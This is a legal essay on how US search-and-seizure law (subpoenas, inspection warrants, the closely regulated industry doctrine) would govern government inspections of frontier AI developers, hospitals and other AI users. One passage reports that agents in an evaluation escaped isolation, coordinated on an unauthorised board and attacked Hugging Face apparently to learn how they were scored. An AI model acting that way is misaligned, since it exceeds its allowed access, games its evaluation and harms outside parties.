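A subpoena is slower than an agreement. A company that wants to fight an FTC demand must usually discuss it with agency staff within 14 days and petition the commissioners within 20. The commissioners then have 40 days to rule. If they reject the petition and the company still refuses, the agency has to ask a federal judge to enforce the demand, so it may wait two months before reaching a court. Few companies go that far. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety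 incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). But a company that resists can cause a long delay. In *McLane Co. v. EEOC* (2017), a grocery distributor was still fighting an anti-discrimination agency's subpoena roughly a decade after the events behind it.

Judges rarely refuse to enforce a subpoena, though they may narrow one that would seriously disrupt the business. The bicycle shop's owner could properly object that a 50-page demand would take a month to answer, even if OpenAI could give the same demand to a team of lawyers. Under *United States v. Powell* (1964), a court should also refuse to enforce a subpoena issued for an improper purpose such as harassment. Curi notes that Anthropic told investors it expected disproportionate government scrutiny to continue, but a company needs evidence of bad faith to win on this ground. In August 2025, a federal judge found such evidence and temporarily blocked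 an FTC demand to the watchdog group Media Matters as probable retaliation for its reporting.

A subpoena doesn't give officials a right to enter a building. In *Donovan v. Lone Steer* (1984), an inspector served a subpoena for wage records in a motel's public lobby. The Supreme Court held that he needed no warrant, because the subpoena gave him no right to enter the parts of the motel closed to the public. Subpoenas work best for things that already exist. The FTC can demand a developer's past test results and require written answers about them. It is much harder to say whether the FTC could make the developer run new tests or keep a model open to government evaluators. To get a copy of the model's weights, the agency could argue that they are simply files, but a judge would probably ask why it needed them when it could have the test results.

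The recipient of a demand doesn't have to be the company under investigation. The FTC also planned to send demands to third-party AI organisations, and an outside evaluator's notes may be more revealing than the developer's account.

### What counts as a fair chance to object

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* made the chance to object a general requirement for administrative searches. The U.S. Supreme Court held that, without consent, an emergency or a similar justification, the target must have an opportunity for precompliance review, meaning a ruling from a neutral decision-maker before any penalty for refusing. Under the Los Angeles ordinance, a hotel owner who refused to show police the guest register committed a misdemeanour punishable by six months in jail and a $1,000 fine, and officers could arrest the owner on the spot. The Court gave the example of a hotel that police searched ten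 times a day for three months without finding anything, whose owner could still refuse the next search only by risking arrest.

The Court did not prescribe a form for this review, but it described one that would be enough. The officer fills in a simple subpoena, for which the officer needs no probable cause, and gives it to the owner. An owner who objects can ask a neutral decision-maker, such as an administrative law judge, to cancel it. If the officer reasonably suspects that the owner will tamper with the register, the officer can guard it until the hearing, which should come quickly. A 2002 Justice Department report had counted about 335 federal subpoena powers, so the Court doubted that this procedure would burden regulators much.

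An AI statute that follows this model should name someone other than the official making the demand to hear objections, and give the company a realistic number of days to raise them. Penalties should start only after the company disobeys a ruling. A fine that grows every day while the judge considers an objection could frighten the company into dropping it, which would defeat the purpose of the review. The FTC's procedure is constitutional even though the commissioners judge objections to their own demands, because only a federal judge can make a company comply.

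An officer can protect a guest register by standing beside it, but an AI company's evidence keeps changing as logs expire and engineers replace models. The equivalent protection is probably an order to preserve the logs and a copy of the current model while the dispute continues. Federal law already has a narrow version of this. Officials can require email and messaging providers to preserve existing records for 90 days while they apply for a court order or warrant.

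### Getting an inspection warrant

If the company refuses to let the regulator enter the building, examine the computers there or run tests on them, the regulator needs a warrant or an exception to the warrant requirement. *Camara v. Municipal Court* made such warrants available without suspicion of wrongdoing. Roland Camara refused to let housing inspectors into his San Francisco flat, and the city prosecuted him. The Supreme Court held that the inspectors needed a warrant but changed what they had to prove to get one. Probable cause exists if reasonable legislative or administrative standards for inspecting an area apply to the particular building. Those standards may depend on the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the neighbourhood. The inspector doesn't need to know anything about the condition of the individual flat.

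The Court gave three justifications. First, courts and the public had long accepted area inspections. Second, no other method would find enough of the hazards, because many, such as faulty wiring, can't be seen from the street. Third, the searches were neither personal nor aimed at finding evidence of crime. The second justification applies well to a diagnostic model, because nobody outside the hospital can see the bleeds it misses. The third is weak for any inspection that includes patients' scans or users' conversations, because those are personal.

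*Marshall v. Barlow's* showed how the standard works for businesses. An inspector from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, arrived at an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, which had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner, Bill Barlow, turned the inspector away because he had no warrant. The Court held that OSHA could get a warrant by showing that it had picked the firm under a general plan based on neutral sources, such as how employees are spread across industries in an area and how often the agency wants to inspect each type of business. The Court thought the owner would also learn from the warrant what the inspector could look at.

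The Court assumed that most businesses would let inspectors in without a warrant, and that warrant applications for the rest would not burden judges much. A judge can usually deal with an uncontested application in days, but a determined opponent can make the process take much longer. The Supreme Court ruled for Barlow more than two and a half years after the inspector's visit. A warrant is valid only within the issuing court's territory, so an Illinois judge could authorise a visit to the hospital but not to the frontier developer's servers in Texas.

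The law firm Akerman estimates that the Illinois law covers perhaps a dozen companies. With so few, the simplest neutral plan is to inspect all of them on the same schedule. There is little reason to draw lots, which would leave plenty of room for suspicion about the draw.

### A plan for inspecting hospitals

Hospitals are numerous enough to need a selection method. Suppose Illinois required hospitals to retest a diagnostic model after every software update or change of scanner, and to log every bleed that it missed. Suppose also that the state told its Department of Public Health to check, and that 120 hospitals use these models. The department might adopt a plan along these lines before it inspects anyone:

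- The plan covers every licensed hospital that uses a diagnostic model on patients, taken from a register that hospitals update each January.
- The 40 hospitals that put the most scans through a model get an inspection every two years, and the other 80 get one every four years. That makes 40 inspections a year, 20 from each group.
- An official who does not supervise the inspectors draws each year's hospitals at random from those still due, and keeps a record of the draw.
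- The department may postpone an inspection only for reasons that the plan lists, such as a flood or a major emergency at the hospital. It handles complaints separately.
- Two inspectors spend up to two working days at each hospital. They read the model's log for the past 12 months with patients' names removed, interview the person responsible for the model, and run a standard set of 200 test scans on a workstation that no clinician is using.

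If the 400-bed hospital came up in the draw and refused, an inspector would apply to a judge with a sworn statement, or affidavit. It should contain:

1. The law that authorises the inspection and the rules that the department is checking.
2. A copy of the plan, with the date on which the department adopted it.
3. The hospital's group, the date of the draw and its result.
4. Any complaint or dispute involving the hospital that the department knows about, and a statement that it played no part in the selection.
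5. When the inspectors asked to enter, and who refused.
6. The rooms, records and tests that the warrant should cover, and what it should exclude.
7. The dates and hours of the visit, and a deadline for reporting back to the judge.

*Barlow's* does not require the fourth item, but that item gives the judge something to check beyond the agency's word that it has a plan. If the agency states in its affidavit only that the hospital was on a list, a judge may refuse the warrant, as some judges have done with OSHA.

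The department can lawfully skip the draw and go straight to hospitals that report many missed bleeds if its plan says so in advance and applies the same threshold to every hospital. Without such a plan, it needs specific evidence of a violation, and missed bleeds may not be evidence of one, because a model that meets every legal requirement will still miss some. In *United States v. Mar-Jac Poultry* (2018), OSHA visited a poultry plant after an accident and then asked to inspect for other hazards because the plant's injury log showed many injuries. The Eleventh Circuit refused because injuries can occur where nobody has broken a rule.

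An inspection warrant is not enough once officials are looking for evidence of a crime. In *Michigan v. Clifford* (1984), investigators entered a burned house hours after firefighters had left and searched it for evidence of arson, and a majority of the justices found the search of the upper floors unlawful. If the hospital inspectors come to believe that an administrator has forged the log, they should stop and let the police apply for an ordinary warrant.

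### Arriving unannounced

If a company refuses an inspection and the inspector returns a week later with a warrant, the company has had a week's notice. OSHA raised this problem in *Barlow's*, and the Court replied that the agency could get a warrant before its first visit, without telling the business. In *Patel*, the Court confirmed that police can use such a warrant, called *ex parte* because the judge hears only one side, to obtain hotel registers. A company can still challenge the warrant, either in court after the search or by refusing entry and risking punishment for contempt if it loses.

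Surprise matters more when a company could quickly change what inspectors would see. A developer cannot rewrite a year of training records overnight without leaving traces, but it could easily send the inspectors' prompts to a more cautious version of its model, and a hospital could undo a faulty update the evening before a visit. Under *Camara*, officials should normally seek a warrant only after they are refused entry, unless they have a complaint or another good reason for immediate entry. An agency that wants to arrive unannounced should therefore explain in its affidavit what it expects to change if the company is warned. If the only concern is that logs will disappear, an order to preserve them is enough and less intrusive.

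### Inspection powers that already exist

All of this depends on a statute that gives an official the power to demand access. As of late 2026, AI-specific laws mostly require companies to report, while older laws for medicine and banking give inspectors far more power.

| Law or regulator | Who it applies to | What officials get | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| California frontier law | Frontier developers | Safety frameworks, risk summaries, incident reports | January 2026 |
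| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Similar reports, and a filing every two years | January 2027 |
| Illinois frontier law | Frontier developers | Similar reports, and a redacted yearly audit report | Filing in 2027, audits in 2028 |
| California's 2026 audit laws | Private AI auditors | A register of auditors | By January 2029 |
| FTC | Most for-profit businesses except banks | Documents, answers, testimony | Now |
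| FDA | Makers of medical devices | Entry to premises, and records | Now |
| Medicare inspectors | Hospitals that treat Medicare patients | Wards, records, staff | Now |
| Bank examiners | Banks and many of their suppliers | Almost everything | Now |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state frontier laws and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But under transparency rules, officials mostly see what developers choose to write. Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear mechanism for checking that a developer follows its own safety framework. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* notes that New York's law does create an oversight office. Attorneys general can also use their general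 subpoena powers to seek information from developers.

Illinois tries to fill the gap by requiring large developers to hire a private auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary to judge whether the developer has complied, but the developer may forbid note-taking and copying, or make the auditor read files on its premises. The developer then sends the state a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Trade groups objected that there are no accepted standards or licences for AI auditors yet, while OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

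This arrangement is close to the accounting model, so a Fourth Amendment challenge would probably be weak, except perhaps to the penalties. If a developer refuses to hire an auditor, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation. A judge hears the company's objections before it pays, but the penalty is for a refusal that has already happened. In a subpoena case, the judge first orders the company to comply and punishes it only if it disobeys. A court that reads *Patel* strictly might require that sequence here too. Legislators could remove the doubt by letting a developer ask for a ruling before it risks a penalty.

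In September 2026, California enacted two laws that regulate AI auditors but don't give state officials access to AI companies. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The other creates a state register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from assessing whether companies' internal controls comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

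The company that made the hospital's diagnostic model faces much stronger powers. Software that analyses scans to find bleeds is a medical device under federal law, and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors may enter places where companies make devices, at reasonable times, after showing credentials and a written notice. Refusing them is a federal offence, so the FDA's power to enter without a warrant depends largely on the exception for closely regulated industries. The FDA has less power over the hospital, which only uses the device. But if the model moves a patient with a bleed down the queue and the patient dies, the hospital must report the death within ten working days, and FDA officials may read its records of such events.

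Bank examiners have the widest access. They may examine all of a national bank's affairs, including any AI model it uses to approve loans or detect fraud, usually on site and at least every 12 to 18 months. Under the Bank Service Company Act, when another company performs certain services for a bank, examiners may examine that work as if the bank had done it itself. If a bank used the frontier developer's model to keep its accounts, federal examiners could probably examine the developer's work for the bank. They could check how the developer protects the bank's data and whether the service is reliable, but they would have no general right to test what the model can do for anyone else.

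## Whether AI companies belong to a closely regulated industry

Bank examiners and FDA inspectors can arrive without a warrant largely because courts treat the industries they inspect as closely regulated. People in these industries can expect less privacy, so a legislature may let inspectors in without a warrant, and without first giving the owner a chance to object, if the statute meets three conditions that the Supreme Court set in 1987. If frontier developers belonged to a closely regulated industry, the invented developer could no longer, under such a statute, do as Bill Barlow did and turn an inspector away until a judge ruled. The Supreme Court has recognized four closely regulated industries, rejected two attempts to add others, and never considered AI.

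### Liquor and guns

A federal agent who was a guest at a New York caterer's party noticed a possible breach of the liquor tax laws. Agents later came to the premises without a warrant and asked the company's president to open a locked storeroom. When he refused, one of them broke the lock and took bottles the agents suspected had been illegally refilled.

The caterer won in *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), but only because Congress had made refusing entry an offence and had not authorised agents to force their way in. The Court thought Congress could have given agents broader inspection powers. Officials in England and the colonies had inspected liquor businesses without warrants, and in 1791, the year the states ratified the Fourth Amendment, Congress gave federal officers the same power over distillers and importers. Given this history, no one entering the liquor trade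 could reasonably expect to keep inspectors out.

In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless search of a gun dealer's storeroom, though it accepted that federal gun regulation was less deeply rooted in history than liquor regulation, and the statute was only four years old. A policeman and a Treasury agent had visited a pawnshop operator with a federal licence to sell sporting weapons. They checked his books and asked him to unlock the storeroom, telling him that they did not need a warrant. Inside they found two sawn-off rifles that his licence did not cover. The Court thought that inspections were crucial for tracing weapons and preventing violent crime. The dealer had also chosen a heavily regulated business, accepted a federal licence, and received a copy every year of the laws setting out his duties and the inspectors' powers.

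### Employers and quarries

The government then tried to bring nearly every employer into the category. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), it argued that interstate businesses were already used to close supervision because of a 1936 law on the pay and hours of government contractors' employees. The Court was unconvinced, because rules on wages do not prepare a plumbing firm for inspections of every detail of its working conditions. The firm also had not agreed to searches by doing business across state lines, since very few businesses have no effect on interstate commerce. The Court distinguished the liquor and gun trades, which had a long tradition of close government supervision that every newcomer must already know about.

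That emphasis on tradition lasted three years. In July 1978, a federal inspector went to the quarries of the Waukesha Lime and Stone Company to check whether it had corrected 25 safety violations found on an earlier visit. After about an hour, the company's president, Douglas Dewey, stopped the inspection and demanded a warrant. Stone quarries had come under federal safety inspection only in 1966, and the company argued that this was too recent to count as a long tradition.

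The Court ruled against the mining company in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981). It held that whether inspectors need a warrant depends on how pervasive and regular the regulation is, and that the regulation's age is only one important factor. The Court reasoned that if age were decisive, Congress could never authorise warrantless inspections of new industries such as nuclear power, even if the industry was dangerous and the programme carefully designed. Mining was among the country's most hazardous industries, Congress had written the statute for mines alone, and the statute fixed a minimum number of inspections a year.

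Justice Rehnquist agreed with the result because anyone could see most of the quarry without entering it, but he rejected the reasoning. He wrote that Congress had regulated illegal drugs pervasively for longer than it had regulated mining, yet the Court would still strike down a law that let officers search suspected drug premises without warrants. His objection is fair, and the majority did not answer it. The best reply is probably that drug dealing is not a lawful trade with rules an inspector could check.

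### Junkyards and hotels

On 17 November 1982, five plain-clothes police officers walked into Joseph Burger's fenced lot in Brooklyn, where he took cars apart and sold the pieces. They asked for his licence and his "police book", a record of the vehicles and parts in his possession. He had neither. The officers copied identification numbers from the cars and parts, checked them against a police computer, and arrested him for possessing stolen property.

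In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court found vehicle dismantling closely regulated even though New York had regulated the trade only since 1973 and had provided for inspections only since 1979. Dismantlers had to register, pay a fee, keep the police book and display their registration number, or face criminal penalties. Thirty-eight other states had similar inspection laws. Car junkyards were too new to have a long history of their own, but the Court saw them as a branch of the older trade in scrap and second-hand goods. Junk shops in New York had been subject to warrantless inspection for at least 140 years.

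In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, the case about guest registers, the city argued that hotels were a closely regulated industry, so it could inspect them under the relaxed rules even if it had to give other businesses a chance to object. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. It had identified only four closely regulated industries in 45 years, and it found that nothing inherent in running a hotel posed "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

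The city pointed to its rules on licences, taxes, posted prices and hygiene, which the Court called a hodgepodge. Every business in Los Angeles needs a licence, and many have to meet sanitary standards. The Court said that if such general rules were enough, it would be hard to think of a business that did not qualify. It cited a brief on that point from Google, which now makes frontier models. The city also appealed to the long history of regulating inns. A Massachusetts law of 1786 made innkeepers provide food and lodging for travellers, but the Court pointed out that a duty to serve guests is different from a duty to allow searches.

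### What courts look for

Judges weigh several factors drawn from these cases. They consider how long the industry has been regulated, but they give more weight to how detailed the rules are, and the rules must target that industry rather than business in general. The government can more easily justify inspections if the industry is dangerous, especially if it is also new. The underlying question is whether the rules are so comprehensive that an owner "cannot help but be aware" that inspectors will come from time to time for specific purposes.

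Courts disagree about how much danger matters in deciding whether an industry is closely regulated. According to the Tenth Circuit's *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), a leading treatise on searches describes *Patel* as a departure, because lawyers had commonly assumed that the category depended on owners' expectations and not on the risk of harm. The Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits now treat danger as one factor among several, while the Eighth Circuit seems to require it. The Tenth Circuit weighs the history of warrantless inspections in the trade, how extensively and intrusively the trade is regulated, whether other jurisdictions have similar rules, and whether the trade would threaten the public if unregulated.

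Lower courts have treated industries as closely regulated much more readily than the Supreme Court has. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that sues to limit warrantless inspections, lists 18 kinds of business that lower courts have put in this category. The list includes banks, insurers and nursing homes, but also barbershops, taxidermists, convenience stores and people who sell rabbits for research. A regulator might argue that if barbershops qualify, companies whose models can break into corporate networks certainly should.

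That argument is weaker than it sounds. Courts decided most of the cases on the list before *Patel*, and might now decide some of them differently. In one of those cases, about day care, the Ninth Circuit also warned that needing a licence does not by itself make a business closely regulated. Even when a trade is closely regulated, warrantless inspections of it can be unlawful. In 2018 the Sixth Circuit accepted that dealers in precious metals are closely regulated, but held that Ohio had not shown that it needed to inspect all of their books without a warrant.

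### Dog breeders and dog trainers in Kansas

The most useful recent case for a frontier developer concerns Scott Johnson, who trains bird dogs on the Kansas homestead he shares with his wife, Harlene Hoyt. Kansas required him to have a licence and treated his acceptance of it as consent to inspections. Since 2018 state law had barred inspectors from giving advance notice, and the state charged $200 if nobody let them in within 30 minutes.

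When the couple sued, Judge Kathryn Vratil dismissed the case. She found that kennels like Johnson's were pervasively regulated and that he had known for more than 22 years that his business was subject to inspection, Courthouse News reported. In June 2024 the Tenth Circuit revived the Fourth Amendment claims and sent them back to her.

Much depended on how the court defined the industry. Kansas wanted to treat all businesses that house animals alike. The court agreed that a business cannot escape a reasonable regulatory scheme because of some quirk, but it separated boarding and training kennels from breeders, dealers and pet shops. Dogs in a training kennel belong to customers, who care about their treatment more than any inspector does and can take their business elsewhere, while a breeder's puppies do not yet have such owners. Federal law had long regulated people who sell dogs as pets,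 but never boarding or training kennels. Of the 34 other states the court found that regulate pet businesses, only 20 regulate boarding or training kennels, and only nine allow routine inspections of those kennels without notice or a warrant, far fewer than the 38 that inspected junkyards.

The court also refused to count the inspection clause itself as evidence that kennels were closely regulated. Owners might well expect inspections once a statute provides for them, but if that were enough, any statute could authorise warrantless inspections just by providing for them. Kansas's detailed rules on housing, feeding and cleaning did count in the state's favour. Its 33 years of inspecting boarding kennels counted for little, because the trade was neither new nor dangerous when the inspections began.

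After a trial in May 2025, Judge Vratil changed her mind. In *Johnson v. Smith* (2025), she noted that Kansas had conceded that running a kennel is not inherently dangerous, and that the state's attorney general and livestock commissioner had both originally opposed regulating boarding kennels. Kansas argued that kennels were an emerging industry because their numbers were growing, but she looked instead at whether they were new when regulation began in 1991. She permanently barred routine surprise inspections of boarding and training kennels without a warrant, but left the state free to inspect breeders and pet shops as before. Farm Journal's *Warrantless Searches of Private Homesteads by State Officials Ruled Unconstitutional* reports that the state's agriculture department accepted the injunction.

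She also barred Kansas from requiring kennels to agree to the inspections in order to renew their licences. A state that licensed frontier developers therefore could not make otherwise unconstitutional inspections lawful through a clause deeming the developers to have consented.

### Why frontier developers might qualify

The regulator's best authority is the nuclear power passage in *Dewey*. Frontier AI is new, and a rule that only old trades can be closely regulated would exempt it when the public knows least about its risks. After *Patel*, the Tenth Circuit likewise wrote that a new industry posing a substantial new threat could qualify without any history of regulation. Under Judge Vratil's approach, AI also passes the test that kennels failed, because states began regulating frontier developers while the industry was still young.

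A narrow definition of the industry would help the regulator. In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Co. v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2023), the Fifth Circuit refused to let the government justify tracking charter boats by pointing to the regulation of commercial fishing. Businesses usually cite this reasoning to argue that they fall outside a closely regulated industry, but it also gives the regulator a reason to define the industry precisely. "Software" could never be a closely regulated industry, while "training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations" describes perhaps a dozen companies engaged in one unusual activity.

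The evidence of danger became much stronger in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August, that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation was scored. A court would care that the harm came from the developer's own testing, not from a customer's misuse of a product. Such testing is an ordinary part of making these models, much as explosive gas is an ordinary part of mining.

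On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. Both OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest range without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened this network and planted no way to break in, so the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

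In this test, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A developer would reasonably say that the results therefore show little about what customers can do with its released product. A regulator could answer that developers keep versions without safeguards on their own servers, where a thief might steal them or an employee might misuse them. Nobody outside the company can check how well it protects those versions.

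A developer has notice because it crosses the threshold deliberately. Its lawyers know which duties the three states attach to models of that size, and that Illinois will soon add yearly audits. Like the gun dealer in *Biswell*, the developer chose a business that it knew was under government oversight.

### Why they probably do not qualify yet

The developer would answer that the government monitors AI companies but does not regulate them closely. The table compares frontier AI with the industries that courts have already classified.

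| Trade | Regulation at the time | Similar laws elsewhere | Main danger | Closely regulated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquor (*Colonnade*, 1970) | Warrantless inspections since before 1791 | Federal law | Tax fraud | Yes |
| Guns (*Biswell*, 1972) | Licences and records under a 1968 statute | Federal law | Violent crime | Yes |
| Quarries (*Dewey*, 1981) | Federal safety inspections since 1966 | Federal law | Accidents and disease | Yes |
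| Car junkyards (*Burger*, 1987) | Licences since 1973, and a much older scrap trade | 38 other states | Car theft | Yes |
| Hotels (*Patel*, 2015) | Licences, taxes, prices, hygiene | Not decisive | None inherent | No |
| Boarding and training kennels (*Johnson*, 2025) | Detailed rules on care since 1991 | 9 other states | None inherent | No |
| Frontier AI (late 2026) | Safety frameworks and incident reports | 3 states in all | Cyberattacks and loss of control | Undecided |

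In the danger it poses, frontier AI resembles the industries that courts have held to be closely regulated, but it differs from them in the table's other columns. The state AI laws mostly let developers decide what their safety practices should be, whereas mine operators must follow detailed federal safety standards, which inspectors check on a schedule.

The regulator could point out that New York's junkyard rules were thin too, as Justice Brennan complained in his dissent in *Burger*. Nobody regulated the condition of a dismantler's premises, its hours or its equipment, and New York City imposed similar or stricter requirements on bowling alleys, coffeehouses, locksmiths and sightseeing guides. The majority upheld the inspections anyway, so a thin scheme can be enough. But the majority could rely on more than a century of junk shop inspections and on the laws of 38 other states, and a regulator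 of frontier AI has neither. No government had a tradition of inspecting software companies before AI.

Another objection is that the argument is circular. If regulation reduces a company's expectation of privacy, a legislature can remove the company's privacy protection by regulating it more. Justice Stewart, the only dissenter in *Dewey*, objected that quarry owners could hardly have consented to restrictions imposed after they went into business. He warned that Congress could now single out any industry as dangerous, regulate it substantially and then send in inspectors without warrants. Justice Brennan, dissenting in *Burger*, called it "obvious bootstrapping" to cite the inspections themselves as proof of close regulation, and *Patel* and *Johnson* have since come close to adopting that part of his dissent.

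The objection cannot be accepted in full, because every closely regulated industry became one through legislation, and *Dewey* let Congress give existing quarries that status. But courts can set the inspection clause aside and ask what the remaining rules would lead an owner to expect. Suppose that Illinois amended its frontier AI law to let state officials enter a developer's offices without a warrant. Under the rest of the law, the developer hires its own auditor, and the state sees only a redacted report. Someone reading those rules would expect letters from the attorney general rather than a visit, and the right to redact suggests that the legislature regards a developer's files as private.

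The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI do not make AI a closely regulated industry, because the companies invited them. Los Angeles made a similar argument in *Patel*, pointing out that hotels had long left their registers open to the public. The Court replied that some hotels' choice to do so had little bearing on whether officials could inspect the registers without consent.

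Danger is the regulator's strongest argument, but the developer can dispute that too. Congress had extensive evidence of deaths and injuries in mines before it regulated them. New York's governor could cite more than 130,000 stolen cars in 1976, with losses above $225 million. The evidence about AI consists mainly of a few incidents and a larger number of tests. After *Johnson*, a court might well hold a trial on whether AI is dangerous enough, with METR's investigators or British officials as witnesses. The developer would then have to explain why its own published warnings about its models should not count against it.

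A court would probably not treat AI companies as closely regulated if a state simply added warrantless inspections to one of the current frontier AI laws. A federal statute would have a much better chance if it set detailed rules for securing weights, testing models and containing agents, applied only to the largest developers, and told them how often to expect inspectors. Its chances would improve further if those rules had been in force for some years before the first warrantless inspection, because developers would have had time to adjust their expectations. Congress may not want to wait that long, and *Dewey* does not strictly require it to.

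In *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's highest court refused to follow *New York v. Burger* under the state constitution and struck down the same junkyard inspection law that the Supreme Court had upheld. New York inspectors would therefore have to get a warrant or give the developer a chance to object first, even if federal courts came to treat frontier AI as closely regulated.

### Businesses whose own trade opens them to inspection

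Some deployers of AI may already be open to inspection for reasons unrelated to AI. Lower courts have treated nursing homes and medical providers as closely regulated, and hospitals already have many inspectors. A health official with statutory authority to inspect a hospital could probably inspect its diagnostic model as they would a scanner or a drug cabinet, since the model determines which patients a radiologist sees first. The official would not need to show that AI is itself a closely regulated industry.

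The hospital would have some good arguments against this. In 2004 the Ninth Circuit refused to treat clinics that provide abortions as closely regulated, partly because doctors and patients have a high expectation of privacy. The hospital could make the same point about head scans. It could also argue that its expectation of privacy is reduced only for what the health rules govern. In *Barlow's* the Court wrote that owners in closely regulated industries cannot expect privacy "over the stock of such an enterprise", which in the decided cases meant bottles, guns and car parts. The exception might therefore cover the diagnostic model and its log, but not the chatbot that the finance office uses to draft letters. An official from a general AI agency with no role in health care would have a weaker claim to rely on the hospital's closely regulated status. Because of these doubts, a health department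 that already has a neutral inspection plan would be wise to get a warrant when a hospital refuses an inspection.

Banks are a clearer case because the Second Circuit held in 1990 that banking is closely regulated. A bank therefore cannot keep examiners away from its lending model on the ground that the model is AI. But the frontier developer would not become closely regulated merely by selling software to a bank.

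The vendor of the hospital's diagnostic model, as a maker of medical devices, is probably in a closely regulated industry itself. In 1981 the Eighth Circuit accepted that drug manufacturing was pervasively regulated, and device makers likewise need federal clearance for many products and follow federal manufacturing rules. Thinking of itself as a software company would not help a start-up much, since the rules apply to what it sells.

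### Everyone who uses AI

Selling bicycle parts is not a closely regulated trade, and the shop would enter the category only if a legislature put everyone who uses AI into it. The shop operates from the owner's home, so an inspector of AI businesses could then ask to see the spare room because the shop uses a $40 chatbot. The exception can cover a closely regulated business run from a home. The Seventh Circuit upheld a warrantless inspection of a gun dealer's home in 1985, and in the same year the Ninth Circuit applied the exception to day care in the provider's own house. The Tenth Circuit followed these cases in *Johnson*, rejecting the couple's argument that the exception never applies to a home.

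*Barlow's* provides a strong argument against applying the exception to everyone who uses AI. The workplace safety statute in that case covered every business with employees that affected interstate commerce, and the government lost because its argument would have made the exception the rule. A law for all AI users would likewise cover law firms, farms, schools and dentists, which have almost nothing in common beyond some of their software. General consumer protection and privacy laws apply to all of them, but so did the wage rules in *Barlow's* and the hotel rules in *Patel* apply to the businesses there, and those rules did not make them closely regulated. Someone who rents a chatbot does not thereby choose to enter a regulated trade, and a business that never chose to use AI may find it built into its email program.

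Legislators might instead single out "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. This category is narrower, but the businesses in it would still vary enormously. In *Dewey*, the Court said the workplace safety statute had failed partly because Congress had not tailored the scope and frequency of inspections to the hazards of each kind of business. A rule for hiring software would have the same fault if it required the same inspections at a shipyard and a bakery. A legislature that wants warrantless inspections of AI in use would be on firmer constitutional ground if it added AI rules to industries that are already closely regulated, as a state could do for diagnostic models in hospitals, and relied on subpoenas and inspection warrants for everyone else.

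## What a law allowing inspection without a warrant must contain

Even if a court accepted frontier developers as a closely regulated industry, officials could not inspect the hypothetical developer whenever they liked. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld New York's junkyard inspections because the statute authorizing them met three conditions, known as the Burger test. The government must have a substantial interest, a reason to inspect without a warrant, and rules that limit inspectors much as a warrant would.

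### The Burger test

The government's interest rarely decides a case. Los Angeles's hotel ordinance failed the test even though the Court assumed that the city might have a good enough reason to want accurate guest registers. A legislature worried about AI-assisted attacks on power grids would have a stronger reason. But the regulatory scheme must serve the government's interest, so that interest also sets an outer limit on the inspection. For example, a law meant to prevent mass casualties would not justify inspecting how a developer calculates pay.

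The necessity condition requires a regulator to show that inspections would not work properly if inspectors first had to get a warrant. New York could show this because stolen cars and parts often pass through a junkyard quickly, so officers had to come often and without warning.

An owner shown a warrant knows that the search is lawful and how far it may go, and the inspector does not get to choose the target. A statute that allows inspection without a warrant must also give owners notice and limit inspectors' discretion, by setting rules on time, place and scope. New York let officers visit vehicle dismantlers during business hours and examine the records that dismantlers had to keep and the vehicles and parts those records covered. The statute did not set the number of visits, but the majority treated that omission as one factor to weigh and upheld the law.

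### Why the mine law passed and the hotel ordinance failed

The mine safety statute in *Donovan v. Dewey* left inspectors few choices about where to go. They had to visit every mine a minimum number of times, return to mines where they had found violations, and go at once when a miner reported a violation or an imminent danger. Mines that gave off explosive gas got visits at irregular intervals of 5, 10 or 15 days, so an operator knew roughly how often an inspector would come but not on which day. The safety standards were all in the statute or the published regulations, and the Secretary of Labor had to tell operators about every proposed new standard.

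Congress also explained why inspectors should not need a warrant. The statute provided that "no advance notice of an inspection shall be provided to any person", and a Senate report noted that a mine operator who had been warned could easily hide hazards. The U.S. Supreme Court deferred to that judgment.

If an operator refused entry, the Secretary could not force a search and had to sue for an injunction. The operator could use the lawsuit to argue that the search went beyond the statute or to ask for special protection. In one such case, a court ordered inspectors to keep a mine's trade secrets confidential. Operators could still be fined for refusing. After Douglas Dewey turned away an inspector, the inspector issued a citation, and an administrative law judge upheld a $1,000 civil penalty, which was still under review when the justices decided his case.

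The Los Angeles ordinance required hotels to have their registers "made available to any officer of the Los Angeles Police Department for inspection". Officers were to avoid disrupting the business where possible, but the ordinance did not specify which hotels they should visit, how often, or in what circumstances. The U.S. Supreme Court compared this with the inspection of underground mines four times a year and of junkyards on a "regular basis", and found no comparable standard in the ordinance.

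The ordinance also failed the necessity requirement. Los Angeles argued that hotels would falsify their registers if they had a chance to object first, but the Court thought that secret warrants, or an officer guarding the register, would prevent that.

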